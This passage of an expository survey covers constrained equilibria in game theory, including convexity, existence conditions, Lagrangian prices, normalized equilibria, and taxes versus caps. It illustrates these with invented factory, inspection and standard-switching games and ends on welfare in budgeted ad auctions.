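Some of these equilibria withstand randomised deviations. Suppose the mediator tells both players to be peaceful with probability 2/3 and, with probability 1/6 for each player, tells only that player to be aggressive. The total is exactly 15. A player who plays Aggressive with probability q when told "Peaceful" gains 5q/6 but lowers the total by 25q/6. To make up for that, the player must play Peaceful with some probability t when told "Aggressive", which raises the total by t/2 but loses the player t/3. Keeping the total at least 15 requires q ≤ 0.12t, so the player gains at most 0.1t from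 the first change and loses t/3 from the second.

### Why a mixture of two equilibria can fail

If a mediator tosses a coin to choose between two ordinary correlated equilibria, the result is also a correlated equilibrium. A player's gain from any fixed deviation is then the average of its gains under the two equilibria. Neither gain is positive, so the average isn't either. The set of correlated equilibria is therefore convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members.

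Bernasconi and colleagues show that constrained equilibria can lack this property. Their example extends the one with actions A and B from the previous section. Player 1 now also chooses between two actions, here called On and Off, and always gets a payoff of 0. Both players have the same cost, with a threshold of zero. Each cell lists player 2's payoff, then the cost.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
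|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays On** | 1, cost 1 | 0, cost −1/2 |
| **Player 1 plays Off** | 0, cost −1 | 0, cost −1 |

In the first equilibrium, which is the earlier one, player 1 always plays On and player 2 plays A a third of the time, so the expected cost is zero. If player 2 deviates to playing A with total probability π, its payoff is π and the cost is π − (1 − π)/2. That cost is at most zero only if π ≤ 1/3, so player 2 can't safely gain.

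In the second equilibrium, player 1 always plays Off and player 2 always plays B, which gives a cost of −1. Player 2 gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to deviate. Player 1 has no reason to deviate in either equilibrium.

In an equal mixture of the two, the probability that player 1 plays On and player 2 plays A is 1/6, so player 2's payoff is 1/6. The expected cost is −1/2, the average of 0 and −1, which leaves player 2 some slack. If player 2 always plays A, the cost is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the expected cost is zero. This deviation is safe and raises player 2's payoff from 1/6 to 1/2.

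The same deviation fails at each of the original equilibria, for different reasons:

| Play before player 2 switches to "always A" | Cost afterwards | Safe | Player 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First equilibrium | 1 | No | 2/3 |
| Second equilibrium | −1 | Yes | 0 |
| Even mixture | 0 | Yes | 1/3 |

The deviation is profitable but unsafe at the first equilibrium, and safe but unprofitable at the second. In the mixture it is both safe and profitable. Gains still average as they do in ordinary games, but the set of deviations that an equilibrium must withstand now depends on the play.

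Every mixture that gives positive weight to both equilibria fails, not only the equal one, because the second equilibrium leaves some slack that player 2 can use to play A somewhat more often. If the mediator uses the first equilibrium 90 percent of the time, for example, always playing A becomes unsafe, but playing it somewhat more often is still safe. Boufous and colleagues also find a non-convex set of equilibria in Chicken when the total payoff must be at least 12.

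Alternating between two arrangements may not be stable, even if both parties find each one acceptable, because one party could stay below the limit under the first and exceed it under the second. This problem arises only if the limit applies to the average over both arrangements. If it applied to each separately and everybody knew which one was in force, alternating would be as stable as the arrangements themselves.

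The set of equilibria is convex again when the cost of a deviation doesn't depend on the play from which the player deviates. A player then has the same safe deviations whatever the play, so the averaging argument for ordinary equilibria applies. Bernasconi and colleagues prove convexity for both exact and approximate equilibria.

Their main case requires both coarse deviations and costs that depend only on a player's own actions. Suppose that in the example A always costs player 2 exactly 1 and B always costs it −1/2, whatever player 1 does. The two equilibria remain equilibria, and in their even mixture player 2 plays A with probability 1/6. Player 2 can safely raise this to 1/3 by playing A one time in five when it hears "B". Player 1 will be playing On some of those times, so player 2 gains 1/15 and the mixture is not an equilibrium. If player 2 were limited to coarse deviations, it could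 commit to A with probability at most 1/3. Player 1 plays On half the time, so this would earn player 2 1/6, the same as obeying.

### When no equilibrium exists

Every finite game has an ordinary correlated equilibrium, but a constraint can leave a game with none. The water example showed this under the own-cost rule. Boufous and colleagues give an example with a shared feasible set:

| | L | R |
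|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 0, 5 |

Without constraints, this game has a Nash equilibrium in which the row player chooses U with probability 5/6 and the column player chooses L with probability 1/2. If the players must instead settle on one of the four outcomes with certainty, none of the four is an equilibrium, because one player always has a feasible and profitable deviation. The row player deviates from (U, L) to (D, L), the column player from (D, L) to (D, R), the row player from (D, R) to (U, R), and the column player from (U, R) to (U, L).

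Tightening the limit further restores an equilibrium. If only (U, L) is permitted, neither player has a feasible deviation, so (U, L) is an equilibrium. The game therefore has an equilibrium with no limit and with the tightest possible limit, but none with the intermediate limit. No equilibrium exists in that case because the feasible set consists of four separate points, so the players can't randomise between them.

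#### Strict feasibility

The existence theorem of Bernasconi and colleagues assumes strict feasibility. For every correlated strategy, every player and each of that player's costs, the player must have a safe deviation that brings the cost to −ρ or lower, where ρ is a fixed positive number. This must hold even when the other players behave in ways no agreement would allow.

The theorem derives its result for correlated play from one for independent play. Altman and Shwartz's constrained Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies in which each player does as well as it safely can, and it always exists under strict feasibility. Such an equilibrium is also a constrained Phi-equilibrium, whatever deviations Phi contains. Bernasconi and colleagues (2025) explain why. When players randomise independently, a player learns nothing from its recommendation about what the others will do, so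 any deviation has the same effect as switching to some other mixed strategy. Since no player can gain by safely changing its mixed strategy in a constrained Nash equilibrium, no player can gain from a safe deviation in Phi.

The margin ensures that a player with a safe strategy x can always find a safe strategy close to x after the others change their play slightly. This is the half of Debreu's continuity requirement that was new in his proof. Suppose x only just meets the threshold, and another strategy s is safe by the margin ρ. If the player plays s with a small probability λ and x otherwise, its expected cost is at most −λρ, so the others can change their play slightly without making this mixture unsafe.

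Strict feasibility is sufficient for an equilibrium to exist, but not necessary. The factories have a line of equilibria when the lake cap is 1, even though that cap fails the condition. If factory 2 always runs dirty, then even if factory 1 runs clean, the expected number of dirty factories is exactly 1, which leaves no margin below the cap. A cap of 1.1 would leave a margin of 0.1.

#### Convex feasible sets

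Boufous and colleagues state a theorem that doesn't require a margin. A constrained correlated equilibrium exists if the set C of feasible correlated strategies is non-empty, convex and compact (closed and bounded). The lake cap meets these conditions, but the set of four separate points above isn't convex.

The proof in the 2023 preprint follows Nash's. It defines a map that shifts each feasible strategy towards the results of the profitable feasible deviations, giving more weight to those with larger gains. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous map from a compact convex set to itself leaves some point unchanged. According to the proof, such a point must be an equilibrium.

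But the map need not be continuous, because the list of feasible deviations changes from point to point. For example, if both factories always run clean, factory 1 can switch to always running dirty and gain 1 while just meeting the cap. If factory 2 runs dirty even one time in a million, the same switch breaks the cap, so the map leaves it out. The weight of this deviation therefore drops suddenly to zero, and Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply.

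A later step also looks incomplete. It averages over all players' profitable deviations and concludes that a player would have to earn more than it does. But another player's deviation may lower that player's payoff, so the contradiction doesn't follow. The theorem may still be true, but the preprint doesn't prove it.

In some cases, existence doesn't depend on this proof. If C contains an ordinary correlated equilibrium, the inclusion result guarantees existence, even if C isn't convex. If C is the set of strategies that satisfy a finite list of cost constraints, and strict feasibility holds, the theorem of Bernasconi and colleagues guarantees it too. In their equilibrium, no player gains from a deviation that is safe for that player, and every deviation that stays inside C is safe in this sense.

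#### A weaker promise, with some slack

In their 2025 paper on complexity, Bernasconi and colleagues assume only that each player always has a safe deviation, which may have a cost exactly at the threshold. They consider this assumption mild because it is reasonable to give players an action with zero payoff and zero cost whatever the others do. In exchange, they accept approximate solutions, in which expected costs may exceed the threshold by a small slack ν, both in the agreed play and after a deviation, and a player may still gain up to ε by deviating.

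An invented inspection game shows why the slack matters. A factory earns 1 when it runs dirty and 0 when it runs clean. An inspector can visit or stay home. A visit is worth 1 to the inspector if the factory is dirty and −1 if it is clean, and staying home is worth 0. The factory must never be caught running dirty, so its cost is the probability of being caught, with a threshold of zero. The inspector has no constraint. The factory can always stay safe by running clean.

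This game has no constrained equilibrium under the own-cost rule, with or without a mediator. In safe play, the inspector never finds the factory dirty, so the inspector loses 1 on every visit and would rather not visit. An equilibrium therefore cannot include any visits. But if the inspector never visits, the factory can safely run dirty all the time, and then the inspector would gain by visiting.

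If the factory may be caught with probability up to 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which it runs dirty half the time and the inspector independently visits 2 percent of the time. The inspector is indifferent between visiting and staying at home. The factory is caught with probability exactly 0.01, so it can't safely run dirty more often. As the allowance shrinks, the visits become rarer, but the factory still runs dirty half the time. When the allowance reaches zero, the visits stop and the factory can run dirty as often as it likes without being caught.

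The factory runs dirty half the time if small breaches are tolerated, but never if small gains are tolerated instead, however small the tolerances are. Suppose the factory must still never be caught, but a player may pass up gains of up to 0.01. The inspector can then visit 1 percent of the time while the factory always runs clean. The inspector loses 0.01 on average, which is within the tolerance, and the factory can't run dirty at all without risking a catch.

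Bernasconi and colleagues credit the 2024 conference version of Boufous and colleagues' paper with removing the need for strict feasibility. Even if that result holds for shared feasible sets, it can't extend to exact equilibria under the own-cost rule, because the inspection game has no exact equilibrium under that rule. If the feasible set were shared, the inspector would also be forbidden to cause a catch, and the game would have an equilibrium in which the factory always runs dirty and the inspector always stays at home.

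#### Independent play in a non-convex region

Without a mediator, the feasible region is often not convex, even if the costs are simple. Suppose the regulator limits how often both factories run dirty at once, so that p1·p2 ≤ 1/4. The pairs (1, 1/4) and (1/4, 1) both meet this limit, but their midpoint, (5/8, 5/8), exceeds it with a product of about 0.39. Rosen's existence theorem doesn't apply because it requires a convex region, but Debreu's theorem still applies because each factory always has the safe option of running clean. The equilibria are the pairs whose product is exactly 1/4.

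*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves that equilibria exist in some cases that neither theorem covers. The proof requires all players to share the same constraints. Each player's payoff, and the amount by which each constraint is met, must be concave in that player's strategy when the others' strategies are fixed. This makes each player's set of feasible choices convex, even if the joint region isn't. Wherever one or more constraints bind, each player must also be able to relax all of them at once by changing only its own strategy.

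In one example, each of two players picks a number between 0 and 1, and the product (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2) must lie between two small positive bounds. The feasible region consists of two separate curved pieces. If player 1 picks 1/2, player 2 has no feasible reply. This violates Debreu's condition, but the new theorem still guarantees an equilibrium.

The proof works within one connected piece of the region. Jordan and Kamgarpour show that such a piece can shrink continuously to a point without leaving itself, which lets them use a more general fixed-point theorem than Brouwer's. They then have the players choose their best feasible replies one after another, because simultaneous replies could combine into a point outside the region. Each player changes only its own strategy, so if the point is the same after every player has replied, no player has changed strategy and the point is an equilibrium.

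They also show where this argument fails. If the product only has to be at least zero, the region is two squares that touch at (1/2, 1/2). Player 1 must choose at least 1/2 when x2 is slightly above 1/2 but may choose anything when x2 is exactly 1/2, so its options, and possibly its best reply, change abruptly there.

This region still has an equilibrium, though, if payoffs are concave in each player's own number. Restricted to either square, the game is an ordinary one and has an equilibrium. The upper square's equilibrium can fail in the full region only if it is the touching point and some player wants to lower their number. The lower square's can fail only if it is the touching point and some player wants to raise their number. They can't both fail, because if the touching point is an equilibrium of the upper square, no player wants to raise their number from there.

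## Incentive conditions with a price on the cost

Bernasconi and colleagues rewrite the test for a constrained equilibrium so that it covers every deviation in Phi, safe or not, and penalizes each deviation for the cost it causes. The penalty per unit of cost is a Lagrange multiplier.

### The best safe deviation and its price

Fix a correlated strategy z. Player i's best safe deviation solves

maximise u_i(φ_i ⋄ z) over φ_i in Φ_i, subject to c_i(φ_i ⋄ z) ≤ 0.

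Now attach a price of zero or more to each of the player's costs, and write η for the list of prices. The Lagrangian of the problem is the payoff minus the priced cost:

L(φ_i, η) = u_i(φ_i ⋄ z) − η · c_i(φ_i ⋄ z).

With thresholds at zero, a deviation that exceeds a threshold pays for the excess, and one that stays below it gets a credit. A safe deviation never pays anything, so its L is at least as high as its plain payoff. At any prices, then, the highest L over all of Φ_i is at least the payoff of the best safe deviation. Bernasconi and colleagues' first lemma, a strong duality result, says that the right prices close the gap:

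max over safe φ_i of u_i(φ_i ⋄ z) = min over η ≥ 0 of max over φ_i in Φ_i of L(φ_i, η).

They derive this from a general min-max theorem. Ordinary linear programming duality also gives it, because for a fixed z the payoff and costs are linear in the entries of φ_i, and linear inequalities describe Φ_i. (In games with many steps the corresponding equality can fail, as a later section explains.)

A safe z is therefore a constrained ε-Phi-equilibrium exactly when each player i has some list of prices η_i for which

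u_i(z) ≥ u_i(φ_i ⋄ z) − η_i · c_i(φ_i ⋄ z) − ε for every φ_i in Φ_i.

So "no safe deviation pays" has become "no deviation pays once its cost is priced".

The left side has no price in it, which restricts the prices. Suppose ε = 0 and obeying is one of the deviations. For that deviation, the condition becomes η_i · c_i(z) ≥ 0. Since z is safe, none of its costs is positive, so the sum must be zero, and a price can be positive only on a cost that is exactly at its threshold. A player with slack on every cost therefore has only zero prices and faces the ordinary incentive condition. This is the earlier result that some player must be at a threshold in a new equilibrium.

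The prices also depend on the play being tested. In the example with On and Off, where two equilibria had an unstable mixture, player 1 always plays On in the first equilibrium. If player 2 then plays A with total probability π, its payoff is π and its cost is 3π/2 − 1/2. At a price of 2/3, L equals 1/3, the payoff player 2 earns by obeying, for every π. At a lower price "always A" would look profitable, and at a higher price "always B" would. In the second equilibrium player 1 always plays Off, so player 2 gets a payoff of 0 and a cost of −1 whatever it does. L then equals the price, which has to be 0.

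The mixture of the two equilibria can fail because no single price works for both. Once the prices are fixed, the incentive condition is a set of linear inequalities in z, so if two equilibria satisfy it at the same prices, any mixture of them does too. The section on computation covers an algorithm by Bernasconi and colleagues that uses this fact by trying many lists of prices.

### How strict feasibility bounds the price

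Strict feasibility puts a ceiling on the prices. Let V be the payoff of the best safe deviation at z, and let η be the prices that attain the minimum. Let s be a deviation that keeps every cost at −ρ or lower. At these prices s earns a credit of at least ρ times the total price, and no deviation has an L above V, so

V ≥ u_i(s ⋄ z) + ρ · (sum of the prices in η).

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so V is at most 1 and u_i(s ⋄ z) is at least 0, and the prices therefore add up to at most 1/ρ. If they added up to more, the credit for playing s would alone exceed the highest payoff in the game, and so exceed what any safe deviation can earn. The second lemma states this bound, which holds for every z, so the search for prices can be limited to totals of at most 1/ρ.

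The derivation needs a single deviation that leaves a margin on all the costs at once. Bernasconi and colleagues use such a deviation in their proof, but their assumption as worded allows a different one for each cost, which matters only when there is more than one cost. With m costs, an equal mixture of the m deviations guarantees a margin of only ρ/m on each, so the assumption as worded supports a bound of m/ρ.

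In the inspection game, if the factory may be caught with probability up to 0.01, running clean leaves a margin of 0.01, so the bound is 100. In the equilibrium, the inspector visits 2 percent of the time. Running dirty all the time instead of never adds 1 to the factory's payoff and 0.02 to its probability of being caught, so the price is 1/0.02 = 50. With an allowance of a, the inspector visits with probability 2a and the price is 1/(2a), which grows without limit as a falls to zero. When a is zero, the factory has no margin, so there is no bound, and the game has no equilibrium, as shown in the previous section.

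### Why a fixed fine does not replace the cap

In the factory game under the cap p1 + p2 ≤ 1, factory 1's Lagrangian is

3 + p1 − 3·p2 − η·(p1 + p2 − 1).

Raising p1 changes L at the rate 1 − η, so the price η must be 1 at any equilibrium where both factories sometimes run dirty. L is then 4 − 4·p2 for every p1, which is what factory 1 earns at that point on the line. The same goes for factory 2.

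If the regulator drops the cap and instead charges each factory a fixed fine t whenever it runs dirty, no value of t makes the set of equilibria the line p1 + p2 = 1. Each factory gains 1 − t by running dirty, whatever the other does, so both always run dirty if t is below 1 and always run clean if t is above 1. If t is exactly 1, both are indifferent, and every pair of probabilities is an equilibrium, including the one where both always run dirty.

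At a price of 1, each factory is indifferent, so only the cap holds total pollution at 1. A fine imposes the priced condition without the cap, and its price is set in advance rather than fitted to the factories' play.

### Rosen's normalized equilibrium

Nothing so far says that different players must face the same price. When they share a constraint, the ratio of their prices can be used to choose among the equilibria. Write λ_i for player i's price on the shared constraint. Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, define a normalized equilibrium as one for which there are positive weights r_i with

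r_1·λ_1 = r_2·λ_2 = … = r_n·λ_n.

A player with a higher weight thus faces a lower price. If players share several constraints, the ratio between two players' prices is the same for every constraint, as *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria* (2022) explains.

*The invisible polluter* (Contreras, Krawczyk and Zuccollo, 2008) computes such equilibria for electricity generators that share pollution limits and transmission lines. The method starts from a joint play x and searches the joint plays that satisfy the shared constraints for a y that maximises the weighted sum of what each player would gain by moving alone from its part of x to its part of y. If the highest weighted sum is zero, x is an equilibrium. Because this is one maximisation for all players, each shared constraint has one price, μ. Player i's gain is multiplied by its weight r_i in the sum, so the price in units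 of its own payoff is μ/r_i. The paper describes the weights as a political instrument with which a regulator can distribute responsibility for meeting the constraints.

In the factory game as it stands, weights are a poor way to choose a point on the line. Equal weights allow every point, since a price of 1 works for both factories everywhere on the line, while unequal weights allow only one end. For example, if factory 1's price must be twice factory 2's, factory 1 always runs clean and factory 2 always runs dirty.

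The weights select points in between if the benefit of running dirty tapers off. Replace each factory's gain p by p − p²/2, and read p as the share of its output that a factory makes the dirty way. (If p were still a probability, the expected gain would have to be linear in it.) Factory 1 now earns 3 + p1 − p1²/2 − 3·p2. Its marginal gain from running dirtier is 1 − p1, which is never negative, so the equilibria under the cap are still all the pairs with p1 + p2 = 1. But the prices now vary along the line, because at an interior equilibrium each factory's price equals its marginal gain:

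λ_1 = 1 − p1 and λ_2 = 1 − p2.

If the two factories' prices are equal, then p1 = p2, which gives the point (1/2, 1/2) and a price of 1/2 for each factory. If factory 1's price is twice factory 2's, then 1 − p1 = 2·(1 − p2). Since 1 − p2 = p1 on the line, p1 = 1/3 and p2 = 2/3, and the prices are 2/3 and 1/3. By varying the ratio of the prices, the regulator can reach every point on the line except the two ends, where one price is zero.

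#### What uniqueness requires

Rosen's uniqueness result applies to this class of equilibria. For given weights there is only one normalized equilibrium if payoffs satisfy a condition called diagonal strict concavity. Let g(x) be the list of each player's marginal payoff from its own strategy, multiplied by its weight. The condition is

(x − y) · (g(x) − g(y)) < 0 for every two different joint strategies x and y.

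In words, when play moves from y to x, the weighted marginal payoffs must on balance fall in the direction of the move. For players who minimise costs, *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) expresses this requirement as strict monotonicity of the weighted gradients.

In the linear factory game the marginal gain is always 1, so g(x) − g(y) is zero and the condition fails. With the tapering gain, the left side is −r_1·(x1 − y1)² − r_2·(x2 − y2)², which is negative for any positive weights. The condition can fail even when each player's payoff is strictly concave in its own strategy, because a player's marginal payoff may depend too strongly on what the others do.

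#### What equal prices assume

*Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025) reports that choosing equal weights is so common that many works don't mention it. This choice allows the use of standard solvers but discards the other equilibria.

Hall and colleagues argue that the common defense of equal prices as fair makes sense only if the players' payoffs are measured on a comparable scale. Multiplying one player's payoff by a positive number doesn't change that player's preferences, and so doesn't change the full set of equilibria, but it does change which equilibrium has equal prices. If factory 1's payoff is tripled, its price becomes 3·(1 − p1), and the equilibrium with equal prices moves from (1/2, 1/2) to (3/4, 1/4). In Hall and colleagues' example, two electric cars share a limited charging supply, and each gets half of it under equal prices.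 Tripling the first car's cost raises that car's share to about 66 percent.

For factories whose payoffs are profits in the same currency, equal prices seem a sensible default. But if the regulator has to rely on the factories' reports, each factory has a reason to exaggerate how much it gains from running dirty. Hall and colleagues suggest first choosing an explicit measure of fairness, then picking the equilibrium that scores highest on it. One such measure is the product of the players' improvements over a benchmark, which the Nash bargaining solution maximizes. Rescaling one player's payoff doesn't change which equilibrium maximizes this product.

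### When a tax reproduces the constrained outcome

Suppose players choose independently in a constrained equilibrium. If a tax replaces the constraint and charges each player its equilibrium price per unit of cost, the same choices remain an equilibrium, because no player gains by deviating once the tax is counted. In the linear factory game, however, the tax also allowed other equilibria. A tax reproduces the constrained outcome only if the taxed game has no other equilibrium.

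With the tapering gain it has none. A factory that pays t per unit of dirty output maximises p − p²/2 − t·p, so it chooses p = 1 − t. Without a cap, a tax of 1/2 on both factories gives (1/2, 1/2), and taxes of 2/3 and 1/3 give (1/3, 2/3). Contreras and colleagues propose using the multipliers as taxes for their generators, and point out that this works only if the constrained equilibrium exists and is unique for the chosen weights. If the feasible set is convex, diagonal strict concavity is also enough for the taxed game, because proportional prices on a convex constraint preserve it. But the condition must also hold for unsafe joint play, which the tax does not rule out.

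The regulator also has to know the payoffs. Suppose it sets the tax at 1/2, but the true gain from running dirty is 1.2p − p²/2. Each factory then chooses 0.7, and the total is 1.4 instead of the intended limit of 1. Under the cap, the total would have stayed at 1, and the price at the middle of the line would have risen to 0.7 without anyone calculating it.

A charge on the excess alone behaves differently. Contreras, Krawczyk and Zuccollo, in a related paper on electricity markets, use the multipliers to compute what players would pay if the constraints were violated, and *How to use Rosen's normalised equilibrium to enforce a socially desirable Pareto efficient solution* describes the multiplier as the basis for a threat. Suppose each factory pays a set rate times the amount by which p1 + p2 exceeds 1, and nothing if the total is within the limit. With the original tapering gain, the equilibria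 are:

| Rate | Tax on every unit of dirty output | Charge on the excess only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.8 | (0.2, 0.2) | Every pair with p1 + p2 = 1 and both at least 0.2 |

Both instruments fail to protect the lake when the rate is too low. When the rate is too high, the tax makes the factories cleaner than the limit requires, while the charge on the excess keeps them at the limit but no longer gives a single equilibrium. At a rate of 1 or more, the charge gives the whole line of equilibria, as the cap does.

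The charge on the excess works even in the linear game, where the tax failed. At any rate above 1, a factory gains by running dirtier while there is room under the cap and loses by going beyond it, so the equilibria are exactly the pairs with p1 + p2 = 1.

The second lemma shows that when each player has a single cost and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, any rate above 1/ρ gives exactly the constrained equilibria. At such a rate, the charge for exceeding the threshold is always more than a player can gain over its best safe deviation. The charge must apply to a player's expected cost, not to each outcome separately. Otherwise, a factory that is dirty half the time would pay on its dirty days and get no credit for its clean ones.

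## Effects on welfare

A constraint can raise or lower the players' total payoff, the sum of what they all earn on average. Constrained games often have many equilibria, and the total payoff need not change in the same direction in the best equilibrium as in the worst.

### When the forbidden act harms others

In the factory game, the two factories' earnings add up to

(3 + p1 − 3·p2) + (3 + p2 − 3·p1) = 6 − 2·(p1 + p2).

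Without a cap, both factories always run dirty and their total payoff is 2. Under a cap of b on p1 + p2, every equilibrium has p1 + p2 = b, so the total payoff is 6 − 2b, which is 4 when b = 1 and 6 when b = 0. Any cap below 2 therefore raises their total payoff.

This happens because running dirty earns a factory 1 and costs the other one 3. If it cost the other factory only 0.5, the equilibria would stay the same, since each factory would still run dirty as often as it safely could. But the total would be 6 + b/2, so a tighter cap would lower it. The effect of the cap therefore depends on whether the act it limits harms others more than it benefits the player who commits it. These totals count only the factories. If the lake also supplies a town with drinking water, a cap that lowers the factories' total may still be worth having.

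The best and worst equilibria under a given cap b have the same total earnings but split them differently between the factories. Factory 1 earns 3 − 3b + 4·p1. For caps of 1 or less, the least a factory can earn is 3 − 3b. When b = 1, that minimum is zero, whereas the factory would earn 1 without a cap. Both factories are sure to earn at least as much as they would without a cap only when b is 2/3 or lower.

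### When the forbidden act helps others

A second invented game, the switching game, shows the opposite effect. Two players each use an old or a new technical standard. A player who uses the old standard gets 1 whatever the other player does. A player who uses the new standard gets 2 if the other player uses the old one and 3 if both use the new one.

| | Player 2 old | Player 2 new |
|---|---|---|
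| **Player 1 old** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 new** | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |

Without a constraint, the new standard is always the better choice, so both players use it and their total payoff is 6. Now suppose it is dangerous for the players to use different standards, so the probability that they do may not exceed b.

With b = 0, both players using the new standard is still an equilibrium, because it involves no mismatch. Both using the old standard is now also an equilibrium, with a total of 2. A player who switched alone would gain 1, but the constraint blocks the switch because it would certainly cause a mismatch. Switching to the new standard never hurts the other player, and it helps a player who already uses the new standard.

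To see how long such traps last as the limit loosens, let the players choose independently, and let q1 and q2 be their probabilities of using the new standard. Player 1 earns 1 + q1·(1 + q2), so it always wants to raise q1. The probability of a mismatch is

q1 + q2 − 2·q1·q2 = 1/2 − 2·(1/2 − q1)·(1/2 − q2).

If b is below 1/2, the product on the right must be positive, so safe play requires q1 and q2 to be both below 1/2 or both above it. When both are above 1/2, raising either one makes a mismatch less likely, so each player adopts the new standard with certainty. When both are below 1/2, raising either one makes a mismatch more likely, so neither player can raise theirs further once the chance of a mismatch reaches b. At b = 0.18, for example, both players using the new standard with probability 0.1 is an equilibrium. The chance of a mismatch is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.18, and each player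 earns 1 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 1.11.

Traps exist if and only if b is below 1/2. When b is 1/2 or more and both players' probabilities are below 1/2, a mismatch is less likely than the limit allows, so either player can safely raise its own probability. If one player's probability is 1/2 or more, the other can switch fully to the new standard without making a mismatch more likely, and the first player can then follow.

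For such b, the traps form a curve from (b, 0) to (0, b), and the lowest total on it is 2 + b, at the two ends:

| Limit on mismatches | Total at the worst equilibrium | Total at the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.18 | 2.18 | 6 |
| 0.48 | 2.48 | 6 |
| 0.5 or more | 6 | 6 |

Loosening the limit from 0.18 to 0.48 barely improves welfare at the worst equilibrium, but loosening it further to 0.5 removes every trap. A mediator doesn't change any number in this table, although it adds equilibria in between.

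A coordinated switch would be safe at any limit, because if both players move to the new standard at the same moment, no mismatch occurs and each earns 3. The definition of equilibrium covers only deviations by one player, so it excludes this switch. If the definition also allowed the two players to move together, as considerate equilibrium does for neighbours, no trap would be an equilibrium.

Players who choose independently have to jump to the new standard, because gradually raising their probabilities of using it would take them through a point where a mismatch has probability 1/2. A mediator could make the change gradual by drawing one random signal for both players, so that they always use the same standard and the new one comes up more and more often. With b = 0, every stage of this change is an equilibrium. The mediator therefore makes the change safe, but the players have no incentive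 to make it.

Combining the two games shows how a constraint can improve the best equilibrium and worsen the worst. Suppose two firms share the lake and also choose standards, with a lake cap of 1 and no mismatches allowed. Without these limits, the only equilibrium has total welfare of 2 + 6 = 8. With them, total welfare in equilibrium ranges from 4 + 2 = 6 to 4 + 6 = 10.

### A floor under the total payoff

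A constraint can also apply directly to welfare, like the minimum total payoff that Boufous and colleagues imposed in the game of Chicken. Without a minimum, a correlated equilibrium can give both players at most 7.14 each. The minimum of 14 made 8 each possible, and with a minimum of 12 the researchers found equilibria that give 7.70 each.

A mediator can get the players close to 7.70 each by telling both to be peaceful slightly less than 80 percent of the time, and telling each one alone to be aggressive slightly more than 10 percent of the time. If one player always turned aggressive when told to be peaceful, their total payoff would drop from about 15.4 to about 11.7, which is too low. If that player instead did the opposite of every recommendation, the total would drop to just below 12.

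But this result depends on excluding randomised deviations, as the equilibrium at 8 each does. Since the total of 15.4 is far above the minimum of 12, a player could safely turn aggressive half the time when told to be peaceful. Its own payoff would rise from 7.70 to about 8.35. When players may randomise their deviations, a new equilibrium has to lie exactly at the minimum, so a minimum of 12 can't produce a new equilibrium with a total above 12. The highest totals under the two definitions are:

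| Minimum total | Highest total, deterministic deviations only | Highest total, randomised deviations too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 12 | Just under 15.4 | 14.3 |
| 14 | 16 | 14.3 |
| 15 | 16 | 15 |

With randomised deviations, a minimum improves the best equilibrium only if it is higher than what the players could reach without it. It improves the worst equilibrium at much lower levels. In Chicken, the worst ordinary correlated equilibrium has both players aggressive a quarter of the time and a total payoff of 9.75, so a minimum of 12 rules it out.

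### Auctions in which bidders have budgets

Researchers have studied the welfare effects of constraints most thoroughly in auctions, largely because of online advertising. *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris and Tardos, 2022) reports that automated transactions made up over 90 percent of US spending on digital display advertising in 2022, or more than $123 billion. An advertiser typically sets a budget, and software bids on its behalf in thousands of auctions a day.

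A budget constraint is a cost constraint in which the cost is the bidder's payment and the threshold is the bidder's budget. The payment for a bid depends on the other bids, so a bidder's safe bids depend on what the others do. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) therefore treats an auction with budgets as a generalized game. The paper's equilibrium is a constrained coarse correlated equilibrium under the own-cost rule, and the budget limits each bidder's expected payment.

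#### Liquid welfare and the price of anarchy

The usual measure of an auction's success is the total value that the winners place on what they get. This measure works badly when bidders have budgets. Suppose one bidder values an item at 100 but has only 1 to spend, and another values it at 10 and has 10 to spend. Total value is highest if the first bidder gets the item, but the second can easily outbid it. The survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) gives this problem as the general reason for using another measure, since no auction can come close to the highest total value when bidders are constrained.

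Liquid welfare counts each bidder's value only up to its budget:

liquid welfare = Σ min(value of what bidder i wins, budget of bidder i).

Liquid welfare is the most that a seller who knew every bidder's value and budget could charge for the allocation. It equals ordinary welfare when budgets are unlimited. In the example, liquid welfare is 1 if the first bidder wins and 10 if the second does.

Liquid welfare gives little weight to a poor bidder's strong need, so an allocation with high liquid welfare may leave a lot of value unrealised. In the example, the allocation with the highest liquid welfare yields an actual value of 10 out of a possible 100. A guarantee about liquid welfare therefore concerns what bidders are willing and able to pay more than how well off they are.

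The price of anarchy is the highest achievable welfare divided by the welfare at the worst equilibrium. If it is 2, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimum. When welfare is measured as total payoff, the price of anarchy in the factory game is 6/2 = 3 without a cap and 6/4 = 1.5 with a cap of 1. In the switching game, it is 1 without a constraint and 3 when no mismatches are allowed.

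#### Advertisers who want as much value as possible

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, studied advertisers who try to win as much value as possible, such as sales or clicks, and don't care about leftover money. Each advertiser may face several spending limits, such as a budget or a limit tied to results, like a cap on the average price per sale. The auction must be truthful, meaning a bidder who maximises value minus payment does best by bidding its true value. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For auctions with one slot per search query, they proved that liquid welfare at equilibrium is at least half the optimum.

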